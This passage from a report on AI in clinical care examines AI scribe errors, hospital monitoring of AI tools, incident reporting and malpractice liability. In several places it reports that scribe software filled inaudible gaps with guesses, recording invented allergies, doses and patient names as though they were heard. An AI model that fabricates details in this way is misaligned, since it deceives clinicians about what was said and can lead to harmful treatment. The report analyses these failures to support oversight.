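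If the note leaves the allergy field blank, the nurse may ask about it, but "no known allergies" implies that somebody already has. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a test of a scribe with a camera in which the software recorded an allergy to prawns as no known allergy.

An invented allergy can be even harder to challenge. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is an important early treatment for a heart attack, but staff who saw that entry could have withheld it and felt they were being careful.

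Sorin and Klang (2026) warn in *AI Scribe Safety* that people and software can copy, summarise and code a signed note, so one wrong dose may spread to later medication lists and referral letters. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays. Such a checker can catch a summary that departs from the record, but here the record itself is wrong, so a summary that repeats 500 mg would pass. The barcode scanner at UCSF had the same limit when it matched the boy's pills to a wrong order.

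Besides the clinician, only the patient knows what she said. If she can read the note online, she may spot the missing allergy before anyone prescribes penicillin. But she may never read it, or may assume that the professionals know what they are doing, as the boy with the 39 pills did.

It is reasonable for colleagues to rely on an AI-drafted note that a doctor has signed, because they can't repeat her check and her signature is evidence that she did it. But she may have relied on them to catch mistakes, for example by expecting the pharmacist to notice an error with a medicine. That would be diffusion of responsibility. If she trusted the AI's draft instead, that would be automation bias, which also affects doctors who take diagnostic advice from software. The signed note would look the same in both cases.

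### Can anyone tell that a machine wrote it?

A doctor's signature on a note doesn't show how much of it she wrote, and readers can't reliably tell from the style. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which healthcare staff judged 20 replies to patients, half by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. They correctly identified 73% of the AI's replies and 50% of the doctors', or about 62% overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Newer models may be harder to recognise.

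To trace an error to its source, an investigator would need the recording, the draft and the signed note. The recording shows what people said, the draft shows whether the software got it wrong, and the signed note shows whether the doctor changed it. The Irvine researchers could study edits because the hospital had both the drafts and the final text. But the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) warns that some tools may not keep recordings and transcripts, which makes it harder to verify the tools' accuracy. In the case of the halved dose, an investigator with only the draft and the signed note could show that the software wrote "500mg", but not that the doctor had said something else.

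### Notes before AI

Doctors signed faulty notes long before AI scribes existed. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review of notes made with dictation software reduced the share with a clinically significant error from 63.6% in drafts to 7.8% in signed notes. This is the best comparison here between drafts and signed text.

If doctors at Davis were equally effective, the 5.3% of drafts with a serious error would fall to about 0.7% of signed notes, or about 50 of the 7,545 in the pilot. If they corrected only half of the serious errors, about 200 would remain. The true figure could lie outside this range. Dictation errors are often garbled words that stand out on the page, and the doctor knows what the text should say because she composed it. With an ambient scribe, the software also determines what is left out of the note.

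Copying is another old source of error. A doctor who pastes yesterday's note into today's may carry forward a medicine that the patient has stopped taking. Fox and colleagues cite research in which 54% to 78% of the text in hospital notes duplicated earlier notes. AI could reduce copying by writing from the day's conversation, and in the emergency department study of editing time, AI-assisted notes were much less likely to contain copied text. But AI could also make the problem worse if the next scribe or summariser uses the earlier note as a source.

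Clinicians who write notes from scratch make mistakes too, but they did better than AI in two comparisons. In a US Veterans Health Administration study described by UW Medicine, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits. The gap was widest for a back pain visit, for which The Hospitalist reports scores of 43.8 out of 50 for clinicians and 20.3 for AI. However, the clinicians were working from recordings for a study, and a busy doctor might write a much poorer note. In a comparison by an AI supplier, which Fox and colleagues also cite, reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits.

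A human scribe who can't hear the patient's name or the dose can ask, an advantage that these scores don't measure. Fox and colleagues found that some products filled such gaps with a guess, which produced invented names. One note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. They didn't count how often the products marked a detail as unclear instead.

Neither kind of scribe can reliably catch errors made in the conversation itself. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one product carried 11 of 20 interpreting errors into its notes and another carried 12. A doctor who relied on the interpreter would have heard the same wrong translation, so checking the note against her memory of the visit would not reveal the error.

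### Links, labels and audits

Some hospitals could link each sentence in a draft to the part of the recording it came from. The doctor could click on "500mg" and hear herself say "two tablets". This would be a quick way to check anything she already suspects is wrong, but it would not help her notice the missing allergy, because a missing sentence has no link. To find omissions, the software would have to list the medicines, allergies and diagnoses mentioned in the recording and show which ones the draft left out. This would be the fact-by-fact check that helped the AI models, although the software could also leave items off its list.

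Scribes also omit details because people don't say everything aloud. In the camera test, the scribe could see the medicine packets as well as hear the conversation. It made errors in 46 of 2,160 details (2%), and only 10 of those were omissions. Most of the rest were incorrect details, such as a different drug in a combination tablet, so the clinician would still have to compare the list with the packets.

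A label could tell colleagues that software drafted a note. In breast screening, second readers were more willing to correct a wrong first reading from AI than one from a colleague, so a label might make a nurse more willing to question an odd dose. But if nearly every note has the same label, she will probably stop noticing it, as the doctors at UCSF stopped reading alerts. A more useful label would mark the sentences the doctor left unchanged, or show whether the doctor had confirmed the medicines and allergies. It would also have to be copied along with the text, or the software's error would look like a person's work in the next document.

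Audits can show whether doctors' review works if someone compares the signed notes with the recordings. NHS England requires organisations that adopt scribes to audit the notes continually and to obtain the supplier's error rate, according to Fox and colleagues. Voluntary reports can't replace these audits, because doctors may correct an error without reporting it and can't report errors they miss. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 50,123 visits at UCSF for which doctors could send written comments about the draft. Doctors commented on 467 of the visits, or fewer than 1%. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never sent a comment, and one sent 151. The comments still helped to identify kinds of error, and 18.5% of those that concerned safety were about medicines.

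Doctors who audit their own notes may miss the same errors they missed when signing. In the medical group described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited random samples of their own notes and considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined every note before submission. A doctor who forgot an allergy when she signed a note is likely to have forgotten it when she audits the note. Another person with the recording would do better, but would have to listen to the whole visit.

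Software could do part of that work cheaply. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on having AI check their 565 notes, or less than a dollar each. A hospital would need approval, though, to send real conversations to the companies that run the models. The sample also has to be large enough to show real differences. A subset of 115 notes gave an error rate between 20.5% and 36.6%, which is too wide a range to distinguish two products whose true rates differ by ten points or to detect a modest decline in how carefully doctors check.

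Each of these measures takes time in the doctor's day. If a clinic uses the time an AI scribe saves to schedule more patients, the doctor may have to review the morning's notes in the evening, when she remembers least about those visits. A few minutes after each visit would let her check for missing facts while she still remembers them. This would use up some of the time saved, and managers who judge the software by the number of visits would see only the lost time.

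## How hospitals assign the checking of AI and record its errors

A doctor who corrects an AI-written note protects one patient. Unless she reports the error, the hospital doesn't learn that the software makes that kind of mistake, and the next doctor may miss it. Hospitals therefore need people to check each output and to monitor how well the software performs across all patients. The clinician who uses an output is usually responsible for checking it, but it is often unclear who is responsible for the monitoring.

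### Faults that no single patient reveals

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a fault that nobody could find by checking one case. Suppose that software estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and she turns out not to have it. This isn't necessarily an error, because one in five such patients should not have the disease. But if the software gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the software is faulty.

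A doctor who kept a tally might notice a fault that large, but most faults would be smaller. If the software estimates a risk at 20% when it is really 10%, a doctor who follows up ten patients would see, on average, one case instead of the predicted two, and chance could easily produce either. Among 1,000 patients, there would be about 100 cases instead of 200, a gap too large to put down to chance. Even careful doctors can't find a fault like this without the results for many patients.

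Some faults affect only one group of patients. A specialist interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) imagined a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women. One nurse sees it fail, another sees the same thing a few months later, and each thinks it was a one-off. Both may have checked carefully and corrected the result, but nobody has connected the two cases.

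A model can also become less accurate as the hospital changes, a problem specialists call drift. New treatment guidelines, different patients or a new scanner can make the hospital's data differ from the model's training data.

Monitoring a screening program's average accuracy can't replace checking individual orders, because a program that judges 99.9% of orders correctly may still pass a fatal dose.

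### What hospitals report about testing

Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of hospitals' information technology. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, they found that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, which estimate things such as a patient's risk of deteriorating. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

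Most hospitals probably test at least some of their models for bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asked each hospital what share of its models it had evaluated on its own data. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2023, 62.6% of hospitals tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 45% did so for bias. Nong's figures closely match these. Adding the hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models raises the totals to 80% and 73%. These larger totals may overstate how much testing hospitals do, because a hospital with 20 models could count after testing one.

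Testing became more common in 2024, when the survey also asked about monitoring after launch for the first time:

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | All or most models | Some or a few models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Tested for bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitored after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The last column is the most worrying, because nearly one in five respondents didn't know whether anyone was monitoring the models, while hardly any said that nobody was. The survey is addressed to whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. Some of the hospitals where the respondent didn't know probably do have a department that monitors the models. But if that department stopped, a chief information officer who didn't know about the monitoring would be unlikely to notice.

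In the same survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluating predictive AI. About two thirds named a committee for predictive AI, 60% named department heads, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. A quarter named four groups.

This arrangement could be sensible. In banks, front-line staff, risk managers and auditors all examine the same financial models, but each has a different task. A hospital could have a committee test a model before launch, a department review its results every month, and an auditor confirm that the reviews took place. The answers don't show whether hospitals divide the work like this. If they don't, each group may assume that another is looking at the results, as the clinicians in Houston may have done when two of them received the same alert.

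All of these figures are self-reported, and only about half of the hospitals answered. They also cover only predictive models, while the newest growth is in generative AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. They found that 73% of hospitals used ambient scribes and 42% used AI to draft messages to patients. They measured what hospitals had adopted and who supplied it, but not whether anyone tested it. The last national figures on testing therefore predate most of today's scribes.

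Among hospitals with those scribes or other generative AI, 61% had some from the supplier of their electronic records, 85% had some from another outside company, and 29% had developed some themselves. MedTech Dive reports that, among hospitals using the earlier predictive models, those that built their own were more likely to test them locally. They presumably have staff who know how. But a hospital that buys a model needs to test it at least as much, because the supplier may have developed it with data from very different patients.

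### Who watches the models

Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 people who work on AI in healthcare, including doctors, computer scientists and legal experts. They found no example of a structured, well-resourced plan for maintaining AI, even at large academic hospitals. This seems to contradict the survey, in which 79% of hospitals said they monitored at least some models. Infrequent checks may explain the difference. The chief medical informatics officer of a major academic hospital told the researchers that it had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and then decided to check its models at least once a year. A yearly check would justify a "yes" in the survey, but a model could be wrong for months before anyone looked.

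Owens and colleagues found participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample isn't representative. All the participants do academic research, and their institutions are probably better equipped than most to monitor AI.

Several interviewees thought monitoring was somebody else's job. A machine-learning researcher doubted it was their role to make sure a model worked well in use, and thought the hospital's IT staff were too overwhelmed by old software to do it. Another computer scientist agreed that IT departments were "too busy keeping the lights on". A legal expert objected to relying on doctors, and compared it to taking every player in a football team off the field except the goalkeeper.

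Owens and colleagues call this a "responsibility vacuum". It resembles diffusion of responsibility. In the seizure experiment, though, all the students could have gone for help, while these experts doubted that any existing group had both the time and the skill to monitor AI. Besides naming someone to do the monitoring, a hospital has to give that person training, data and paid hours.

One computer scientist did recommend something closer to diffusion, suggesting in an interview that a team be drawn from many backgrounds so that, if they got it wrong, they could "all share the blame together". Such a team may well make better decisions because it includes nurses and patients. But if its members join partly to avoid individual blame, they have less reason to make sure that someone follows up.

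Owens and colleagues go further and argue that some of the ignorance is strategic, because hospitals aren't always liable for harms they claim not to have known about. The interviews fit a simpler explanation better. People knew that models could be biased or go out of date, but went ahead because they were afraid of being left behind.

The problem also occurs with other computer systems. At one institution, where nobody had the job of looking for such errors, a laboratory computer system produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

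Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* generally wanted suppliers and healthcare providers to share responsibility for monitoring. One said that suppliers couldn't be left to "mark their own homework". Sharing makes sense if each side has a different task, because otherwise each could wait for the other to act. A supplier knows when it has updated the model, and a hospital knows when it has bought a new scanner, so each can tell the other when the AI needs retesting.

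Another of Owens's interviewees described a better model, used in hospital laboratories. Each laboratory has to validate a test locally, even if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Every certified laboratory must also appoint a director, who can delegate the work but has to document it and remains the single point of contact. A similar rule for AI would give a nurse who notices a strange result one person to tell, and that person could connect her report with one a colleague made last year.

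### Whether official guidance names anyone

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes hospitals and technology companies, issued joint guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. They recommend that every healthcare organisation designate one or more people with technical expertise to lead its use of AI. They also recommend written policies that identify "the responsible parties" for monitoring and evaluating AI tools, with more frequent checks on tools that influence clinical decisions than on those that help with paperwork.

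The guidance lets each hospital decide who the "responsible parties" are. The hospital's own staff, an outside company or the supplier can do the monitoring, and hospitals should discuss it with the supplier before they sign a contract. This flexibility helps a small hospital that has no data scientists. But the responsible parties could be a committee of 12, and the designated leader of AI for a group of hospitals can't watch every model. The guidance also concentrates on governing the tools and doesn't settle which clinician should check a particular patient's result, so two doctors at a hospital that follows all of it could still each think the other is checking the same scan.

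This guidance is voluntary, and so is the certificate based on it, which the Joint Commission launched in June 2026. The certificate covers governance and monitoring, among other areas, but doesn't validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian, a New Jersey health system, was the first organisation to earn it and said every tool "gets traced like a hospital survey", according to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). If inspectors pick a tool and ask staff who monitors it, they could find gaps that don't show in a written policy.

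NHS England requires organisations to continually audit AI-written notes. These audits likewise concern the system's performance, and are in addition to the clinician's duty to review each note.

European law is more explicit about the people who oversee AI. As adopted in 2024, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act obliges an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people of the organisation's choosing who have the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 obliges the developer to design the system so that those people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override it. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties, so hospitals don't have to meet them yet.

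### What an incident report would need to contain

Suppose a man with a head injury arrives at an emergency department at night. Software searches his brain scan for bleeding, and a radiologist is supposed to read the scan. The emergency doctor sends him home, and he returns the next day with a bleed that was visible on the first scan. Someone files a report that reads "AI missed bleed". At least four different failures could have led to that report.

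| What went wrong | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The software found no bleed | The original images, the software's version and settings, and its output |
| The software found the bleed, but the warning was on a screen that nobody had open | A record of what each doctor's screen displayed, and when |
| The radiologist didn't read the scan, or read it and missed the bleed | The written duties for that shift, the viewing log, and a new reading by someone who doesn't know the outcome |
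| The emergency doctor saw no warning and assumed that the radiologist had cleared the scan | Separate accounts from both doctors of what each believed the other had done |

Each failure needs a different remedy. A better model won't help if the warning appears on the wrong screen, and moving the warning won't help if nobody is on duty to read the scan. More than one failure can occur on the same night. If the software found nothing and the emergency doctor took the lack of a warning to mean the radiologist had cleared the scan, correcting either failure might have kept the patient from being sent home.

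The false assumption is the hardest to establish because computer logs don't record what a doctor believed. An investigator has to ask each person what they thought had already been checked, and by whom. The investigator should do this early and interview people separately, because even honest people can misremember, as the pilots did in the flight simulator.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a recent review, recommends recording the system and its version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation where the output materially affected care. The aim is to make it possible to reconstruct events without making staff record everything to protect themselves. These records would show many software faults, but not that one doctor had relied on another, unless her notes mentioned it.

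Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 safety events reported to the FDA over six years. In 82% of them, the problem was in getting the data the AI needed, while 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithm. A report that gives only the AI's wrong answer would make an error caused by a poor scan look like a fault in the model. Mistakes in how people used the devices made up a larger share of the events that harmed patients than of all events.

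Even a complete report on the man with the head injury couldn't show that the software was faulty. If the software finds 95% of bleeds, as its developer promised, it still misses one in 20. To find out whether it has got worse, the investigator needs monitoring results from other patients.

### What American device reports contain

The FDA keeps a public database of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, and hospitals have to report certain events too. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to AI devices. The FDA cleared hundreds of such devices during that period.

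None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 22% and 13% for medical devices in general. Without knowing where or when an event happened, an investigator can't find out which version of the software was running or who was on duty.

Most of the reports concern very few products. In Babic and colleagues' table, the four most reported product types account for 82% of the reports, which doesn't support their claim that fewer than five devices account for over 98%. A machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor together account for 63%. Using either is very different from a radiologist reading a scan or a nurse answering a sepsis alert.

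The official categories can also mislead. The database includes two deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, but neither report contains a reason to blame the device. Another report, classed as an injury, concerns a patient with a serious problem whose heart analysis came back negative. The manufacturer investigated and concluded that one of its analysts, not the software, had made a mistake. That may be true, but the manufacturer had an interest in the answer, and Babic and colleagues want independent investigations of serious cases.

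The codes for types of problem are no more precise. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sorted reports into 27 broad categories. One category covers both ordinary software and AI, so it could include both a wrong prediction and a frozen screen.

Two of the 943 reports in the database bear directly on who checks whose work. Both describe emergency alerts from a remote heart rate monitoring system that never reached the staff who should have received them. Nobody was seriously harmed, but a similar failure could kill someone, and anyone who only counted reports would pay little attention to these two.

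### Why few reports can mean little checking

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for only 36 AI devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. The other devices may be safe, few hospitals may use them, or nobody may have recognised the harm they did.

An error is counted only if someone notices it, suspects the software, knows where to report it and takes the time to do so. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists reasons that events involving medical devices of all kinds go unreported: staff don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work where reporting is uncommon. If staff noticed half of the harmful errors, connected half of those with the AI and reported half of the rest, the database would receive one in eight. For this reason, *Tracking the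 Presence of Software as a Medical Device* warns against using the FDA's reports to estimate how common any event is.

Poor checking makes the count even less reliable, because the people who catch errors are often the ones who report them. Suppose a program makes 100 errors a month. Staff catch and report 60, and the other 40 reach patients. If staff come to trust the program, or each other, and catch only 20, the hospital receives a third as many reports while twice as many errors reach patients. Managers could conclude from the drop in reports that the program had improved.

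Doctors may also stop using a tool without reporting that they have stopped. Babic and colleagues give the example of emergency doctors who ignore a program because they find it unhelpful. Nobody has to report this, because nothing has malfunctioned, but the hospital may still be counting on the program as a safeguard.

High report counts are also hard to interpret. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examines a navigation system for sinus surgery whose manufacturer added AI in 2021. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. To compare these with later reports, we would need to know how many operations surgeons did with each version. Surgeons and lawyers may also be more likely to report a problem once a device has AI.

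Recalls depend less on a clinician noticing a problem. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which (6.3%) had been recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. The 6.3% recall rate is slightly higher than the 5.2% of devices with any adverse event report. The two studies examined different sets of devices, but the comparison suggests that injury and malfunction reports miss many of the faults that companies and regulators eventually find.

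Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every three months any changes to a model's training data or conditions of use. This would reveal updates that hospitals might not hear about. But Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a manufacturer may not know that a hospital has started using its software on different patients. The hospital would therefore still have to do some of the monitoring itself.

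The Joint Commission's guidance recommends that hospitals also send confidential reports, with identities removed, to an independent body. Staff may be more willing to report under those conditions, and hospitals could learn about faults from one another. A hospital should establish what each person involved believed before it removes the names, because nobody can do so afterwards.

To estimate how often the software is wrong, a hospital has to check cases that nobody has complained about. It could ask a clinician to judge a random sample, including cases the software didn't flag, before she sees the software's answers. The sample has to be fairly large. If she finds no serious software errors in 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would be 500 patients a year at a hospital where the software handles 50,000.

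## Who is blamed and who is liable after an error

Clinicians mostly expect to be blamed themselves after an error. Patients also blame hospitals, and the law allows claims against hospitals and developers too, but courts have decided very few cases about a clinician's use of AI. Even if an investigator finds that a radiologist dismissed a correct AI warning about a brain bleed, the patient may blame the hospital that bought the software, and a court may order the radiologist, the hospital or the developer to pay.

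### What clinicians expect

For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 people at one NHS trust in the English West Midlands: 28 clinicians, six AI developers and six administrators. Twenty-eight of the 40 (70%) thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for what happens to patients, and 23 (57.5%) thought developers or the institution should share accountability. At least 11 people must have held both views, which are compatible because a clinician can be the main person accountable without being the only one.

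The sample is small and local, and 18 of the 58 people invited did not take part. Junior and senior staff sat together in some of the focus groups, which may have discouraged disagreement. In the interviews, one administrator described logging every AI recommendation and whether staff followed it. Clinicians worried that such logs don't feed into the trust's process for serious incidents, so the people who decide what went wrong might never see them.

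Nouis and colleagues asked who *should* answer for an error, while *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports who clinicians thought *would* be liable. Researchers put the question to specialists in diabetes and obstetrics who had just used a simulated AI tool in mock consultations with actors, and several answered with one word, "Me". Lawton and colleagues contrast this with a survey by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, in which only 30% of clinicians clearly understood who was responsible for a wrong decision made with AI. The two findings are compatible, because a doctor can expect to take the blame without knowing what the law says.

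Other surveys found different results. *Radiologist burnout* cites one by the European Society of Radiology in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys of people who perform bowel examinations. The share worried about accountability for a misdiagnosis ranged from 12% to 85%, so the pooled figure of 38% is not very informative.

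A London family doctor interviewed for *Implementation challenges of artificial intelligence (AI) in primary care* had used a program that estimates a patient's risk of various cancers. The doctor first thought the program had taken the responsibility away, then realised that somebody still had to decide whether to order every test it pointed to. At least one interviewee suspected that companies wanting no risk would list every possible diagnosis. Such a list would give the doctor more to check and make any omission harder to defend.

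### What patients and the public say

Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians at a Belgian hospital for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. The patients consistently held physicians responsible, and found an error by AI less acceptable than one by a doctor. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians were uneasy about being liable for a system they could neither change nor audit.

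Citeline's *Who is Responsible For AI Gone Wrong?* reports a survey of more than 1,000 endoscopy patients worldwide. Most held both the hospital and the endoscopist responsible for mistakes by devices that use AI.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two experiments, published in *npj Digital Public Health* in 2026, on how the public reacts when care harms a patient. The first compared harm attributed to AI, to a human doctor or to both. People held the hospital more responsible and were more likely to pursue legal action when AI was involved.

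The second experiment varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. In one version, the AI did the main task with limited oversight from the doctor. In another, the doctor reviewed the AI's output, much as a doctor reviews a scribe's draft. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's input. People blamed the hospital less in the third version and said they were less likely to complain.

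The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. This advice is risky because the participants were reacting to a description. A hospital could reduce patient complaints by rewriting its leaflets, while leaving its doctors no time to form their own opinion and so check the AI's.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, who also ran the pilot study of AI results that stay in a patient's file. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied what the jurors learned about the AI, and the results for the brain bleed were as follows.

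| What the AI did | What jurors learned about its errors | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | Nothing | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed | How often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nothing | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each case. Some of the difference in the jurors' judgments is still fair, because a radiologist who has seen a warning has a reason to look again. But the jurors knew that the warning was right, and the radiologist could not have known this when she dismissed it.

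Jurors also see a very unusual selection of cases. The arbitrators in the London breast screening study were nearly always right when they overruled the AI, and only the 93 exceptions could have led to a lawsuit over a missed cancer. If the arbitrators had protected themselves by accepting every warning, they would have recalled about 25 women without cancer for each of the 93 missed cancers.

Bernstein thinks jurors treat AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they learn that it makes errors. That could help a radiologist who contradicted the AI. But it doesn't explain the fall from a half to a third, because in that version the AI had missed the bleed too, and jurors who thought the AI infallible should already have excused the radiologist. If the error rate jurors saw was low, it may have persuaded them that this bleed was unusually hard to find.

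In a later experiment by the same team, reported in Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Doctors who form a view first are also harder to mislead, so a hospital can use this workflow to both protect its staff and improve the check. But the jurors gave credit for a second look that still missed the bleed, and a radiologist could get that credit by briefly reopening the scan.

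### Taking or refusing the AI's advice

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) studied treatment instead of diagnosis. Their participants judged a doctor whose chemotherapy dose had harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

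| Who judged | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against its advice | Unusual dose, as the AI advised | Unusual dose, against its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious typo.) Among the Americans, the AI's support added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor chose, and choosing the standard dose added only 0.29. For the German doctors, the AI's support made a clear difference only when the doctor gave the unusual dose.

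Legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would deter doctors from taking good but unconventional advice from AI. These ratings suggest that doctors take a larger legal risk by rejecting AI advice, especially when it matches standard care. However, even the least popular decision scored above the middle of the scale on average, so participants tended to find it reasonable, and a half-point gap might change few verdicts. Participants also decided alone after reading a short scenario, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another.

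### One missed bleed and three legal claims

In the earlier example, an emergency doctor sent home a man with a head injury who had a bleed in his brain. The man could make three kinds of claim.

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused their injury. Missing a bleed on a scan doesn't prove negligence, because careful radiologists miss some bleeds. The patient would also lose if they would have suffered the same injury with prompt treatment.

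As an employer, the hospital is generally liable for its staff's negligence at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. It can also be liable for its own failings, such as leaving no radiologist on duty or putting the warning on a screen that nobody had open. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* adds deploying an untested tool and failing to train its users.

Under strict product liability, he could claim against the software's manufacturer by proving that the software was defective and that the defect caused his injury, without having to prove that anyone was careless. One missed bleed doesn't show a defect, so he would need evidence about other patients or a faulty update. The hospital and the developer would hold nearly all of that evidence.

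An injured patient can sue more than one party. A court can find several parties liable for the same injury, and they can then dispute who pays what. Their contracts affect that dispute, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that manufacturers often disclaim liability that the clinician still carries.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

In the United States, state law governs most malpractice claims. Lay jurors decide what reasonable care required after hearing from experts each side hired. Many doctors in American hospitals aren't employees, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable for their mistakes. Claims against a developer face further obstacles. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and a manufacturer can often defend itself by showing it gave the doctor an adequate warning.

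A British court asks whether a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted what the doctor did, a test set by the 1957 case of *Bolam*. AI could complicate this test by changing normal practice. If most radiologists came to look again whenever the software raised a warning, one who didn't would find it harder to get respected colleagues to defend that choice. British product liability rests on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented a 1985 European directive. According to Lawton and colleagues, this law fits AI so badly that neither patients nor clinicians have much prospect of holding a developer to account.

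*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* introduced the argument that clinicians may absorb liability for decisions that other people made earlier, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a component. The paper adds that this could worsen the distress clinicians feel after a patient comes to harm.

For hospital doctors in the NHS, the term is misleading about money, because a patient normally claims against the trust, which pays any compensation. But the doctor may still have to answer to their employer and to the General Medical Council, whose proceedings can end their right to practise. One of the diabetes specialists had this in mind when refusing to put their registration "on the line" for a model's statistics. The source of the research funding also matters, because the MPS Foundation belongs to the Medical Protection Society, which defends clinicians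 against claims.

Each European Union country still sets its own negligence law. German judges, for example, rely heavily on a court-appointed independent medical expert, which is why Tacconelli and colleagues included German doctors. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI. It makes manufacturers liable for defects caused by updates under their control and lets courts order them to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

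The directive didn't yet apply in early October 2026. As adopted, it gives member states until 9 December 2026 to change their laws and covers products that reach the market after that date. Software already on sale by then stays under the old rules unless a later modification is substantial enough to make it legally a new product. The directive won't change the law in Britain.

### How little the courts have decided

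Most malpractice claims settle out of court or take years to resolve, so court judgments lag well behind the technology and much of the evidence comes from mock jurors.

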